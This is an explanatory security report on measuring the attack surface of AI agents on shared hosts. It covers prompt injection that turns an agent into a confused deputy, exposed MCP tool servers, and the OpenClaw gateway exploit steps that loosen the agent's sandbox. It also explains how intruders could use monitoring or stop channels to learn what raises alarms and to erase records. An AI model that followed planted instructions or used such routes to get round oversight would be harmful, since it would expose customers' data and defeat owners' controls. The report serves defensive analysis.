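# Attack surface and per-request authorisation for AI agents on shared systems

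## AI agents on shared systems, and how an attack surface is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email service or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can change a record, send a message or pay out money on its own. It often does this on a shared system, which is computing infrastructure that several agents, people or organisations use at once.

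A system's attack surface consists of the entry and exit points, communication channels and stored data that an attacker can use. Each tool, user or software package that the owner adds tends to enlarge it. The owner also has to decide who may do what, and how often to check. Some systems check once, at login or start-up, and rely on that result from then on. Under per-request authorisation, the system decides again before each action whether the party may perform that action on that object at that time.

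### The parts of an agent system

Suppose a company sells kitchen equipment online and runs its customer support on one host, a single server with its operating system and installed software. Three AI agents run on the host. The orders agent answers questions about deliveries, the refunds agent pays customers back, and the accounts agent corrects addresses and contact details. All three use the same customer database, email service and payments service, as do a few human support staff.

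Each agent combines a language model with tools, a memory and credentials. The model only reads and produces text and has no connection of its own to the database. When it produces a request to look up an order, the program around it calls the database tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Memory is whatever the agent keeps between steps or conversations, such as a note that a customer has complained twice. Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that a service accepts as proof of identity or authority. The refunds agent, for example, holds a token for the payments service. The host supplies files, network connections and processor time. Because the agents share the host, a fault in one agent's software may expose the files and credentials of the others.

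The company's developers could write separate code to connect each agent to each service, or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers. An MCP server in front of the customer database publishes a list of functions, each described in ordinary language. The agent's software passes these descriptions to the model, which picks the function that seems to fit. Adding a tool this way takes little work, so tools accumulate.

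A principal is a person, organisation, service or agent whose authority a system can represent, limit and record. The refunds agent is a principal, and so is each member of the support staff. When the refunds agent requests a £40 refund from the payments service, the service has to authenticate the request, which means establishing that it comes from the refunds agent, typically by checking the agent's token. The service should also authorise the request, which means deciding whether the agent may pay £40 to this customer for this order. A payments service that accepts a refund of any size from any caller with a valid token authenticates its callers properly but does almost nothing to authorise their requests.

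Judging any of this requires a threat model, a statement of what the owner wants to protect, from whom, and what those parties can do. For example, the owner of the support host might want to protect customers' personal data and the company's money from outsiders who can send any text to the support address but cannot log in, and from anyone who obtains an employee's or agent's credential.

The outsiders in that threat model can target agents in particular with prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a customer's email complaining about a broken kettle might include an instruction to look up another customer's record and send it to an outside address. A human clerk would find this odd, but the model receives the company's instructions, the complaint and the planted instruction as one run of text,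 and it may follow the planted instruction. If it does, the agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent uses its own genuine credentials.

### From a list of Windows features to a definition

Attack surface measurement is older than language models and comes from operating systems. Software companies commonly judged whether a new release was safer than the last by counting the bugs in its code or the public security bulletins that named it. In 2003, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting opportunities for attack instead, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They argued that a bug count misses undiscovered bugs and gives an obscure flaw the same weight as a dangerous one, while a bulletin count ignores how a particular machine is set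 up, which often determines whether an exploit works.

Howard, then at Microsoft, had already listed 17 features of Windows that attackers tended to use, and his co-authors brought the list to 20. Each feature has a weight. An open socket, where a program listens for network connections, counts as 1.0. An installed service counts as 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a service with both properties counts as 2.1. An enabled account counts as 0.7, plus 0.9 if it belongs to the administrators' group. Adding up the weights for every instance of every feature gives the Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

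Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server switched on scored 598.3, and Windows 2000 scored 342.2. After the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklists, which disable services and remove unneeded accounts, the scores fell to 395.4 and 305.1. Windows Server 2003 scored lowest, and turning on the web server raised its score only slightly. This ordering matched users' experience. The Code Red and Nimda worms affected NT 4.0 machines with the web server far more than those without it, and Code Red did not affect machines in the checklist configurations. Windows 2000 scored lower than NT 4.0 with the web server, but it shipped with the web server already on, and many of its users, including one of the three researchers, did not know they were running one until a worm arrived.

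The method's creators recommended comparing two systems feature by feature rather than relying on totals, because adding sockets to accounts mixes units. A system with many sockets and no accounts can get the same total as one with many accounts and no sockets. The list of features was a bigger problem because it came from one expert's knowledge of one product. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) describes applying the method to four versions of Linux. Manadhata and Wing assembled fourteen kinds of attack opportunity from public vulnerability bulletins but found no systematic way to weight them, so they counted them all equally.

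*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) avoids the need for such a list by basing its definition on how data moves. Many attacks either send data into a system or take data out of it, so the definition covers every resource in the system that an attacker can use to do either. These resources are of three kinds.

- *Entry and exit points* (M) are the methods, that is, the functions in the program's code, that receive data from outside or send data out. A function that reads incoming email is a direct entry point. A function to which it hands the text is an indirect one. A function that writes to a log file is an exit point.
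- *Channels* (C) are the means by which users and other systems connect, such as network sockets.
- *Untrusted data items* (I) are stored data, such as files, cookies and database records, that both the system and the attacker can reach. An attacker who can write to a file that the system later reads has a way in without ever calling the system directly.

The attack surface of a system *s* is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. The triple has no separate element for data that an attacker sends and the system does not keep, because that data arrives through entry points already in M.

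The definition always refers to an environment ⟨U, D, T⟩, where U is a user who represents the attacker, D is a shared data store, and T is the set of all other systems. On the support host, the refunds agent's environment includes the orders agent and the accounts agent. If the company installs a fourth agent that writes notes into the customer database, the refunds agent's attack surface may change even though its code hasn't changed.

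A plain count of the members of M, C and I would treat a harmless function and a dangerous one alike. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each resource a ratio of damage potential to effort. Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using the resource. For a method they read it from the privilege with which the method runs, because an attacker who subverts a method gains that privilege; for a channel they read it from the protocol, and for a data item from its type. Effort is the work of acquiring the access rights that the resource requires. Writing *der* for the ratio, the measure is

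$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} der_m(m),\ \ \sum_{c \in C} der_c(c),\ \ \sum_{d \in I} der_d(d) \right\rangle$$

The result is three numbers, one for each dimension, and the authors do not add them together.

### Tests on mail and file servers

They tried the measure on two IMAP servers, which let mail programs read mailboxes over a network, and two FTP daemons, background programs that transfer files. For the IMAP servers, they scored privilege at 5 for root (the all-powerful account on Unix systems), 4 for the Cyrus server's special account, and 3 for an ordinary logged-in user. They scored effort at 4 for administrator access, 3 for a logged-in user and 1 for anyone at all. A function that runs as root contributes 5/1 = 5 if anyone can reach it without logging in, and 5/3, or about 1.67, if it requires a user login.

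| Server | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus 2.2.10 | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD 1.2.10 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Two of the printed figures do not match the published counts and scores, which give 473.67 for Courier's methods and 322.00 for ProFTPD's. The corrections do not change which server has the larger attack surface in either pair.

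Neither IMAP server has the smaller attack surface on all three dimensions. An administrator who is mainly worried about an intruder gaining higher privileges on the machine would choose Cyrus, and one who is mainly worried about open connections would choose Courier. Administrators need their own threat model to make this choice, because the measure does not include one.

The choice of scores can change which program has the larger measured attack surface. The researchers varied the gap between one privilege level and the next, and between one access level and the next, from 1 to 20. The scores hardly mattered for the IMAP servers, because Courier has so many more entry and exit points that it measured larger in almost every case. The FTP daemons were closer in number, and their ranking flipped. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD measured 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6.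 With a privilege gap of 17 and an access gap of 6, ProFTPD measured 1785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1672.1. The researchers advise a medium gap for privilege and a medium or large one for access, so that neither set of scores dominates the other. This advice is sensible, but two careful analysts can still rank the same pair of programs differently.

An email survey of twenty experienced Linux administrators checked the assumptions behind the method. Nineteen agreed that methods and channels are the right dimensions, and seventeen agreed about data. Fewer, 70 per cent, agreed that the damage-to-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and 20 per cent disagreed. The answers were inconclusive on whether a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicates anything about damage. Some who disagreed pointed out that what a piece of data can do depends on the method that processes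 it, which matters a good deal for AI agents.

The other check used 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. Many bulletins described several flaws, or rated one flaw differently for different versions of Windows, so the set yielded 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. The first figure is weak evidence, because the researchers counted whatever code contained the flaw as the method. In a regression on Microsoft's severity ratings, severity rose with the privilege of the flawed method (coefficient 0.948) and fell as the access rights needed to reach it became harder to get (−0.584), both clearly significant. But Microsoft bases its ratings on impact and difficulty of exploitation, which are closely related to damage and effort. The regression therefore shows that privilege and access rights track Microsoft's judgement, not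 that attackers choose their targets accordingly. The researchers acknowledge that they validated the steps of their measurement method and not the measurements of particular servers.

Their most persuasive evidence is an anecdote about the Sasser worm, which exploited a flaw in a remote interface that anyone could call on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. In Windows Server 2003, Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators, which raised the effort in the ratio, and the worm did not affect that version.

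### A calculation for the support host

The same arithmetic works for the invented company. The scores below are invented too, and they cover the method dimension only.

The agents start with three tools: one reads a customer's record, one sends an email and one proposes a refund for staff to approve. Each tool gets a damage score of 2, and an effort score of 4 because an attacker would need an agent's credential to call it. The company then makes three changes.

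1. It adds an administrative interface so that the refunds agent can alter payment limits. This is a privileged interface, an access point whose use carries more authority than an ordinary user has, and it gets a damage score of 5. The effort stays at 4.
2. It grants an outside payments contractor access to that interface. The contractor is now an authorised recipient, meaning a person, organisation, service or agent with granted access to data or functions. The contractor keeps the password in a shared document, which lowers the effort of reaching the interface from 4 to 2.
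3. It installs a package that formats outgoing email. The package is a dependency, outside software that the system needs and runs, and it opens an entry point of its own with damage 2 and effort 2.

| Stage | Contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools | 3 × 2/4 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Administrative interface | 5/4 = 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Contractor with a weakly protected credential | 5/2 = 2.5, replacing 1.25 | 4.0 |
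| Email package | 2/2 = 1.0 | 5.0 |

The number of entry points has gone from three to five, while the total has more than tripled. Giving the contractor access added no entry points but raised the total by 1.25, as much as building the interface did. That interface now accounts for half the total, so removing it would bring the total down to 2.5. If the company instead made the contractor store the password properly, the effort would return to 4 and the total to 3.75, a worthwhile reduction for an afternoon's work.

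The calculation extends the published approach in one respect, by measuring effort as that of the easiest route to the required access. Manadhata and colleagues set effort by the level of access a method demands, such as administrator or ordinary user, so their measure would not change if one administrator looked after a password badly. Using the easiest route seems more useful for a shared system, where many parties hold credentials of very uneven quality, but it requires more guesswork.

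### What the number leaves out

The scores are judgements. Nobody measured that altering a payment limit is two and a half times as bad as sending an email, and an analyst who scored the interface at 3 would get a total of 4.0 instead of 5.0. A total therefore has no meaning in isolation. The metric is used to compare versions of one system, or different systems that do the same job. The company can compare the support host's configuration this month with last month's, but comparing its 5.0 with another firm's 5.0 would be a mistake. Howard and colleagues gave the same warning about comparing Windows with Linux, since the two have different attack opportunities and face different threat models.

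According to Manadhata and Wing, a larger attack surface indicates that an attacker can exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage. The metric does not count those flaws, and a system may contain many or few whatever the size of its surface. Manadhata and Wing recommend reducing the surface alongside ordinary work on code quality, because vendors ship software with undiscovered flaws.

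The definition excludes side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from something like the time a computation takes, without sending data through an entry point or collecting it from an exit point. The practical measurements are also too low, because Manadhata and colleagues had no tool that could trace all the indirect entry points, and because they found channels and files by watching the programs run, which can miss a connection that opens only under unusual conditions. An agent that loads new tools while it works would be even harder to observe this way. The researchers' damage scores cover technical harm, such as gained privileges. The framework could also accommodate financial loss, which the owner of a payments service cares about most, but the scores leave it out.

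### When any text can act as an instruction

A language model changes the calculation more than any of those limits do. In conventional software, most data cannot make anything happen. Howard and colleagues called the data that can *executables*, and used the term *eval function* for whatever interprets such data and produces an effect. In their account, a typical worm is an executable that travels inside a carrier, such as an email. A browser or mail program extracts it, and an interpreter runs it. This explains why administrators are usually advised to turn off macros in word processors. Doing so removes an eval function for one type of data, so macros in a document can no longer run.

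An AI agent's model acts as an eval function that takes ordinary language as input. A customer's complaint about a kettle can cause a tool call, and so can a delivery note, a product review or a sentence typed into a surname field. The company cannot turn this off as it does macros, because the agent's job is to read customers' text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six government cyber security agencies issued in May 2026, likewise treats every component of an agent system as widening its attack surface.

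This affects each part of the triple. Untrusted data items can no longer be graded by type alone. Manadhata and colleagues reasoned that a file has greater damage potential than a Windows registry entry because a file can contain executable code and a registry entry cannot. But an agent that reads both may take instructions from either. The dissenting administrators in the survey had the better rule for this case, which is that the danger of a text depends on what processes it, here an agent with tools. Storage can also delay the effect, since a sentence that a customer puts into the notes field today may do nothing until the refunds agent opens the record next week.

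Adding an agent changes the importance of channels more than their number. Strangers could always write to the support address, but a conventional mail server only stored what they sent. When an agent handles that mail, a stranger's message can affect the database and the payments service.

The largest shift is in the effort scores for methods. The support host's three tools had an effort of 4 because calling them takes an agent's credential. An outsider who can steer the model doesn't need one, since the agent calls the tool with its own. If an email could do this reliably, the effort would be 1, the score for a method anyone can call. The three tools would then contribute 3 × 2/1 = 6.0, up from 1.5, which is more than the total of 5.0 after the interface, the contractor and the package. Real injections sometimes fail, so the right effort score lies between 1 and 4, depending on the model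 and the filters the company puts in front of it. An effort of 2 would still double the tools' contribution to 3.0.

Conventional programs and AI agents also differ in what counts as a flaw. Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability as a gap between intended and actual behaviour, such as when a program should refuse any input longer than 512 characters but instead runs the code hidden in it. The developer can fix this with a length check, which either passes or fails. No developer can write an equally exact check for whether an email contains a malicious instruction, because honest customers also send instructions, such as to refund an order, change an address or forward a receipt to a husband.

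## Privileged interfaces: what each added access point exposes

If no filter can reliably keep malicious instructions out of an agent's input, the harm from a planted instruction depends on what the agent can reach. An intruder can also bypass the model and connect directly to another service listening on the host. Agent hosts usually have several privileged interfaces, some reached through the agent and some directly: tool servers, administrator and developer ports, the gateway that carries messages to the agent, and any channel for monitoring the agent, stopping it or letting outsiders inspect it.

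### Tool servers

A tool server has whatever authority its owner gave it, which is often far more than its tools need. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) explains that a local MCP server runs as a process on the user's own machine, typically with all of that user's file permissions. The agent's software may prompt the user to approve a tool call, but the approval doesn't limit which files the server can open. Suppose the accounts agent has a tool that reads scanned proofs of address from one folder. An attacker who can influence the file name in the call, perhaps through a customer's email, may get the server to return a different file, such as the one holding the payments token.

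Tools also become more dangerous in combination. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the union of its tools' permissions. An agent with one tool that reads customer records and another that sends email can email the records to a stranger, which neither tool could do alone. A sum of separate scores, such as the attack surface total, leaves out this added risk.

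Agent use is shifting towards tools that act. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, counted 177,436 agent tools from 19,388 servers in public MCP repositories, covering November 2024 to February 2026 (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Action tools make up 36 per cent of the tools, but their share of usage rose from 27 per cent at the start of the period to 65 per cent in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, account for 14 per cent of tools and 45 per cent of usage.

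"Usage" here means downloads, which Stein could match to 3,854 of the servers. A download records an installation, not a tool call, and the data leave out servers that someone else hosts. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Most action tools are for medium-stakes work such as editing files. The shift towards action looks real, but the 65 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of what agents do in companies changes something.

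A remote MCP server is a network service, so anyone who can connect to it can try to use it. Its published list of functions also saves an attacker some reconnaissance. The best measurement of how many such servers lack authentication is in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one an MCP greeting. Of the 7,973 that answered as live MCP servers, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) offered their tools without authentication. Another 29 per cent required a fixed token or key, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program access to an account without handing over the password.

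Many of the open servers probably hold nothing worth stealing, since Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's customer management system, meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The support company could expose its customer database in the same way with one wrong network setting.

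The researchers also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers they tested that used OAuth for authentication. They had to leave out 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls, so the sample probably leans towards less well-defended servers.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested how tool servers behave as well as whether they require a login. Across 640 servers confirmed in July 2026, Padilla counted 687 tool instances that offered a command shell without access controls. A shell runs any command that the server's own account can run, which is about the most access a tool server can give an attacker. Of the 414 servers audited in depth, 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. The study is a single-author preprint. Any count of these servers dates quickly, because 41.6 per cent of those confirmed in one run had disappeared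 three days later.

### Administration and debugging ports

An administration port is more dangerous than most tools because it can change the limits on all of them. On the support host, anyone who controls the payment-limits interface can raise the refund limit and then let the refunds agent pay out through ordinary requests. A debugging port lets a developer pause a running program and read its memory. The documentation for Node.js, a common platform for agent software, also warns that anyone who can connect to its debugging port can run arbitrary code as that process. On an agent host, that code could read any token the process holds.

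Owners often protect these ports by having them listen only on the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. On a shared host, those programs include the other agents and every package they run. Sometimes the agent can reach the administration interface by design. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat applications, gives its model a tool for changing the program's settings. Its developers kept a handwritten list of settings that the model must not change. GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an advisory from May, reports that the list didn't keep up with new settings, so the model could change sensitive ones. A list of permitted settings would have been safer, since forgetting an entry would only have blocked a harmless change.

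### The OpenClaw gateway flaw

An agent gateway receives incoming messages, decides who may talk to the agent and sends back replies. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares it to an operating system's network interface. OpenClaw's gateway also takes commands from the operator, the person in charge of the agent. An attacker who controls the gateway can therefore instruct the agent and rewrite its settings.

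CVE-2026-25253 gave attackers this control. OSV's advisory, *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), traces the flaw to the Control UI, a web page from which the operator manages the gateway. The page read the gateway's address from its own URL without checking it, and connected to that address as soon as the page loaded. An attack had three steps.

1. The attacker makes a link to the Control UI that names the attacker's server as the gateway, and gets the operator to click it or to visit a malicious site.
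2. The page connects to the attacker's server and sends the operator's stored token.
3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the real gateway, loosen the sandbox and the tool policies, and run code on the host.

Listening only on loopback didn't prevent the attack, because it went through the operator's browser, which runs on the same machine. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. It affected any installation where a user had logged in to the Control UI. The corrected version, 2026.1.29, was released on 30 January 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting.

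In attack surface metric terms, the owner had scored the gateway as if an attacker needed access to the machine to reach it, when the attacker only needed one click from someone who already had that access. The flaw wasn't isolated. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's connection interface accounts for 121 of them, the most of any component, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity findings. Advisory counts partly reflect how hard people looked, and the first wave came from a coordinated audit, but researchers were presumably looking at the other components too.

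Many owners also put the gateway on the internet, although its developers intended it for local use. *ASTELD* (2026) cites March 2026 reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing OpenClaw instances, with over 15,000 vulnerable to known remote code execution methods. It attributes the exposure to misconfigured containers, cloud hosting and deliberate choice. These counts are second-hand, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

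### Channels for monitoring, stopping and inspection

Owners add other privileged interfaces for safety. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a person who delegates a task to an agent should be able to see what it did and intervene while it runs. This requires at least a monitoring channel and a stop channel. An outside auditor or regulator may also want a channel.

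A monitoring channel grants read access. On the support host, it would copy every customer message, tool call and result for security staff to examine. An intruder who reaches the channel gets the customers' data without accessing the database, along with any tokens the developers forgot to strip from the logs. The intruder also learns which behaviour raises an alarm. If the channel also allows records to be deleted, the intruder can use it to hide an attack.

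A stop channel lets security staff, and perhaps the company that supplies the agent software, halt the agents. An intruder could use it to shut down customer support on the busiest day of the year, which would be harmful but visible and reversible. The risk is much greater if the channel can also restart agents with new settings, because it then gives administrative control over them. An inspection channel gives outsiders some mix of these powers, and its safety depends on the inspectors' computers as well as the company's.

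A monitor's privilege level affects whether an attacker can disable it. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, including OpenClaw, and found that each ran its file access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over such an agent can bypass the checks, and could switch off a monitor running at that level.

### Two wiretapping systems that served intruders

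Telephone companies have had interfaces for lawful inspection for decades, and their experience is the best evidence of what can go wrong when a shared system has one.

In 2004 and early 2005, intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including those of the prime minister and senior ministers. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case. Vodafone's Ericsson switches contained software for lawful wiretaps, which copies a call to a second line for the police. Vodafone hadn't bought the separate management program for ordering and recording such taps. The intruders installed their own code on the switches, used the dormant wiretap functions directly, and sent the copied calls to prepaid phones. Without the management program, Vodafone had no log of authorised taps to compare with the taps actually running. An update to the intruders'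 code later interfered with text message delivery, and Ericsson discovered the operation while investigating the complaints.

The American case involved wiretap systems in active use. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires US carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In the autumn of 2024, journalists and then the US government reported that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several carriers. The FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA said in November 2024 that the intruders had stolen call records, compromised the communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign intelligence service could use the surveillance information to learn which of its people the United States was watching.

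Cisco's security researchers reported in February 2025 that Salt Typhoon had mostly used stolen logins for network equipment, and a White House official described one administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers. Public accounts don't suggest that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems, but the lawful interface mattered once they were inside, because it had gathered especially sensitive information in one place. The intruders in Greece also needed another way onto the switches, but because of the lawful interface, they didn't have to write a wiretapping system of their own.

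### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

In *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), fifteen computer scientists and security specialists cited the Greek case among their evidence against proposals for "exceptional access". These proposals would have required providers of encrypted services to keep a way for the police to read messages and stored data. Abelson and colleagues made three main objections.

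- *It would reverse good practice.* Modern systems delete the key to a conversation soon after use, so that a later theft reveals nothing about earlier messages. Exceptional access requires someone to keep a usable key.
- *It would add complexity.* Every new feature can interact with the others in ways its designers didn't foresee, and developers would have to build and test this one partly in secret.
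- *It would create concentrated targets.* Whoever holds the keys for millions of users becomes worth a very large effort to attack.

They also asked which governments would get access, since a service that operates in many countries can't easily satisfy one and refuse the rest.

The complexity objection applies almost unchanged to agent hosts. OpenClaw's gateway shows how a convenience as small as connecting automatically can give an attacker control of a whole machine. The concentration objection applies only in some arrangements. If each company keeps the credential for its own stop channel, an attacker who steals one can halt only that company's agents. But the risk is close to the one Abelson and colleagues feared if a supplier holds a single credential that can stop or reconfigure its agents at thousands of companies.

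The objection about good practice is weaker here. End-to-end encryption is meant to keep everyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message, so any third reader defeats its purpose. The owner of the support host can already read what its agents read, so a monitoring channel for the owner's staff doesn't break a similar guarantee. The channel can still create a lasting record of data that the agents would otherwise have discarded, which is a milder form of the same problem. An owner can also remove an interface that turns out to be a mistake, whereas the 2015 paper was about access that the law would have required.

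### The dispute over access points in AI chips

The same argument is now going on about hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions, typically by using shell companies to re-export chips from a third country. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use a mechanism for detecting such smuggling. Its sponsors argued that better detection would also permit looser export rules and larger shipments to partner countries (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

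One such mechanism uses trusted servers at known locations, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes. A server sends a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

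A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 km from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Slow networks only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a smuggler can't fake a short distance without a copy of the chip's secret key near the server.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, told Reuters in May 2025 that he also wanted to prevent chips without a proper export licence from starting up. The argument for remote disabling is that it removes the reason to smuggle a chip, whereas finding a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre doesn't get it back.

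Nvidia objected in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent flaw for hostile actors to find. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found weaknesses. He accepted tools such as remote wiping of a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them. In March 2026, the industry's trade association objected on grounds of feasibility as well, calling the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's own staff had told him the tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this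 in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The feasibility objection has since become much weaker. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks which chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software currently covers more than 100,000 processors. Reber's security objection is still a good one against remote disabling. An attacker who subverts a location check may learn where chips are or make honest owners look like smugglers, but one who subverts a disabling mechanism could shut down data centres in many countries at once, including any hospital or bank services that run there.

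The bill's drafters seem to have accepted this distinction. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the act dated 28 June, states that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. It also orders studies of whether further mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. Its definition of security mechanisms includes periodic audits of the buyer's premises and attestations by a trusted company, so an exporter might comply without adding an access point to the chip.

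The act isn't yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The negotiators had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether the June wording on kill switches had survived.

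### When a safety interface is worth its risk

Supporters of monitoring and stop channels can reply that these precedents show only the harm an interface can do. Without monitoring, an owner may first learn of an attack from customers, and without a way to stop the agent, may keep losing money after discovering the attack. The Greek case partly supports this argument. Vodafone had the wiretap functions but not the program that would have recorded their use, and the taps went on for months.

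Whether an interface is worth adding depends on four quantities. Let *a* be the number of incidents a year in which the interface would help, *s* the average loss it would prevent each time, *q* the yearly probability that an intruder takes it over, and *h* the harm if that happens. Leaving aside running costs, the interface reduces expected losses if

$$a\,s > q\,h$$

Suppose the support company's agents go wrong twice a year and a stop button saves £6,000 each time, or £12,000 a year. If the button can only stop agents and the company keeps its credential safe, *q* might be 1 per cent and *h* £200,000, for an expected cost of £2,000, well below what the button saves. Now suppose a supplier runs the button for 500 companies and can also use it to change their agents' settings. The supplier is a more attractive target and an intruder can do more, so *q* might be 5 per cent and *h* £400,000.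 The expected cost rises to £20,000, which is more than the button saves. A yearly average also doesn't show that all 500 companies would suffer on the same day.

These figures are invented, and *q* would be hard to estimate in practice. Advisory counts show how often researchers find flaws in a gateway but are a poor guide to how often attackers exploit them. An owner can still reduce *h* without knowing *q* by choosing the least powerful interface that does the job. The host can send its logs to a separate machine, so that monitoring needs no open port on the host. An auditor can work from copies of those logs, with customers' details removed, and needs no login.

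Stopping an agent may not need a new interface either. If staff can already cancel the refunds agent's token at the payments service, cancelling it stops the refunds whatever state the agent is in. The company would have to test how quickly the payments service starts rejecting a cancelled token, and check that the agent has no second, unlisted token.

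## Authorised recipients: how each grant of access adds risk

Tokens can easily go unlisted because ordinary users create them. For example, a manager at the support company who wants an outside AI service to summarise the day's customer emails can connect it through OAuth in a minute.

1. The manager clicks "Connect", logs in to the company's email provider and approves a list of permissions, such as reading and sending mail.
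2. The provider issues the service an access token, which may expire within an hour, and a refresh token. The service can exchange the refresh token for new access tokens, often for months, without asking the manager again.
3. The service's supplier stores the tokens on its own servers, which it probably rents from a cloud company.
4. The supplier's software, including any AI agents it runs, uses the tokens to read the mail.

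The manager has approved one recipient, but anyone who can reach the supplier's stored tokens can use the grant. That may include the supplier's engineers, its subcontractors and an intruder on its servers.

The companies behind a grant also change after the user approves it. Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, was independent until the sales software firm Salesloft bought it in 2024, The Record reported. Notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center* list three subprocessors (outside firms that handle customers' data on its behalf) that it added between February and May 2026 for services including Drift. These firms don't necessarily hold customers' tokens. Still, the set of companies that handles a Drift customer's data now is different from the set the customer would have vetted in 2023.

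### Receiving data and being able to act

Some recipients can only read data, while others can also act. If a thief steals a token that can issue refunds, the support company can cancel the token and perhaps recover some of the money. If the token can only read customer records, cancelling it stops further reading, but the thief keeps any records already copied.

Honest recipients also keep copies of data. When Salesforce, which hosts companies' customer records, cut its connection to Salesloft in 2025, Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would keep working with the data they had last synchronised. Connected applications often store such copies so that they run quickly. To remove the data, the owner has to ask the supplier to delete it and trust that it has done so.

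Read access can also give someone the ability to act. If a customer has pasted a password into a support email, anyone who can read the mailbox can log in as that customer. An owner should judge a read-only grant by the most dangerous thing in the data, which may be a credential for another system.

### The chance that at least one recipient fails

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises a given recipient within a year. The recipient gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the recipients' fortunes are independent, all *n* of them get through safely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that an attacker compromises at least one is

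$$1-(1-p)^n$$

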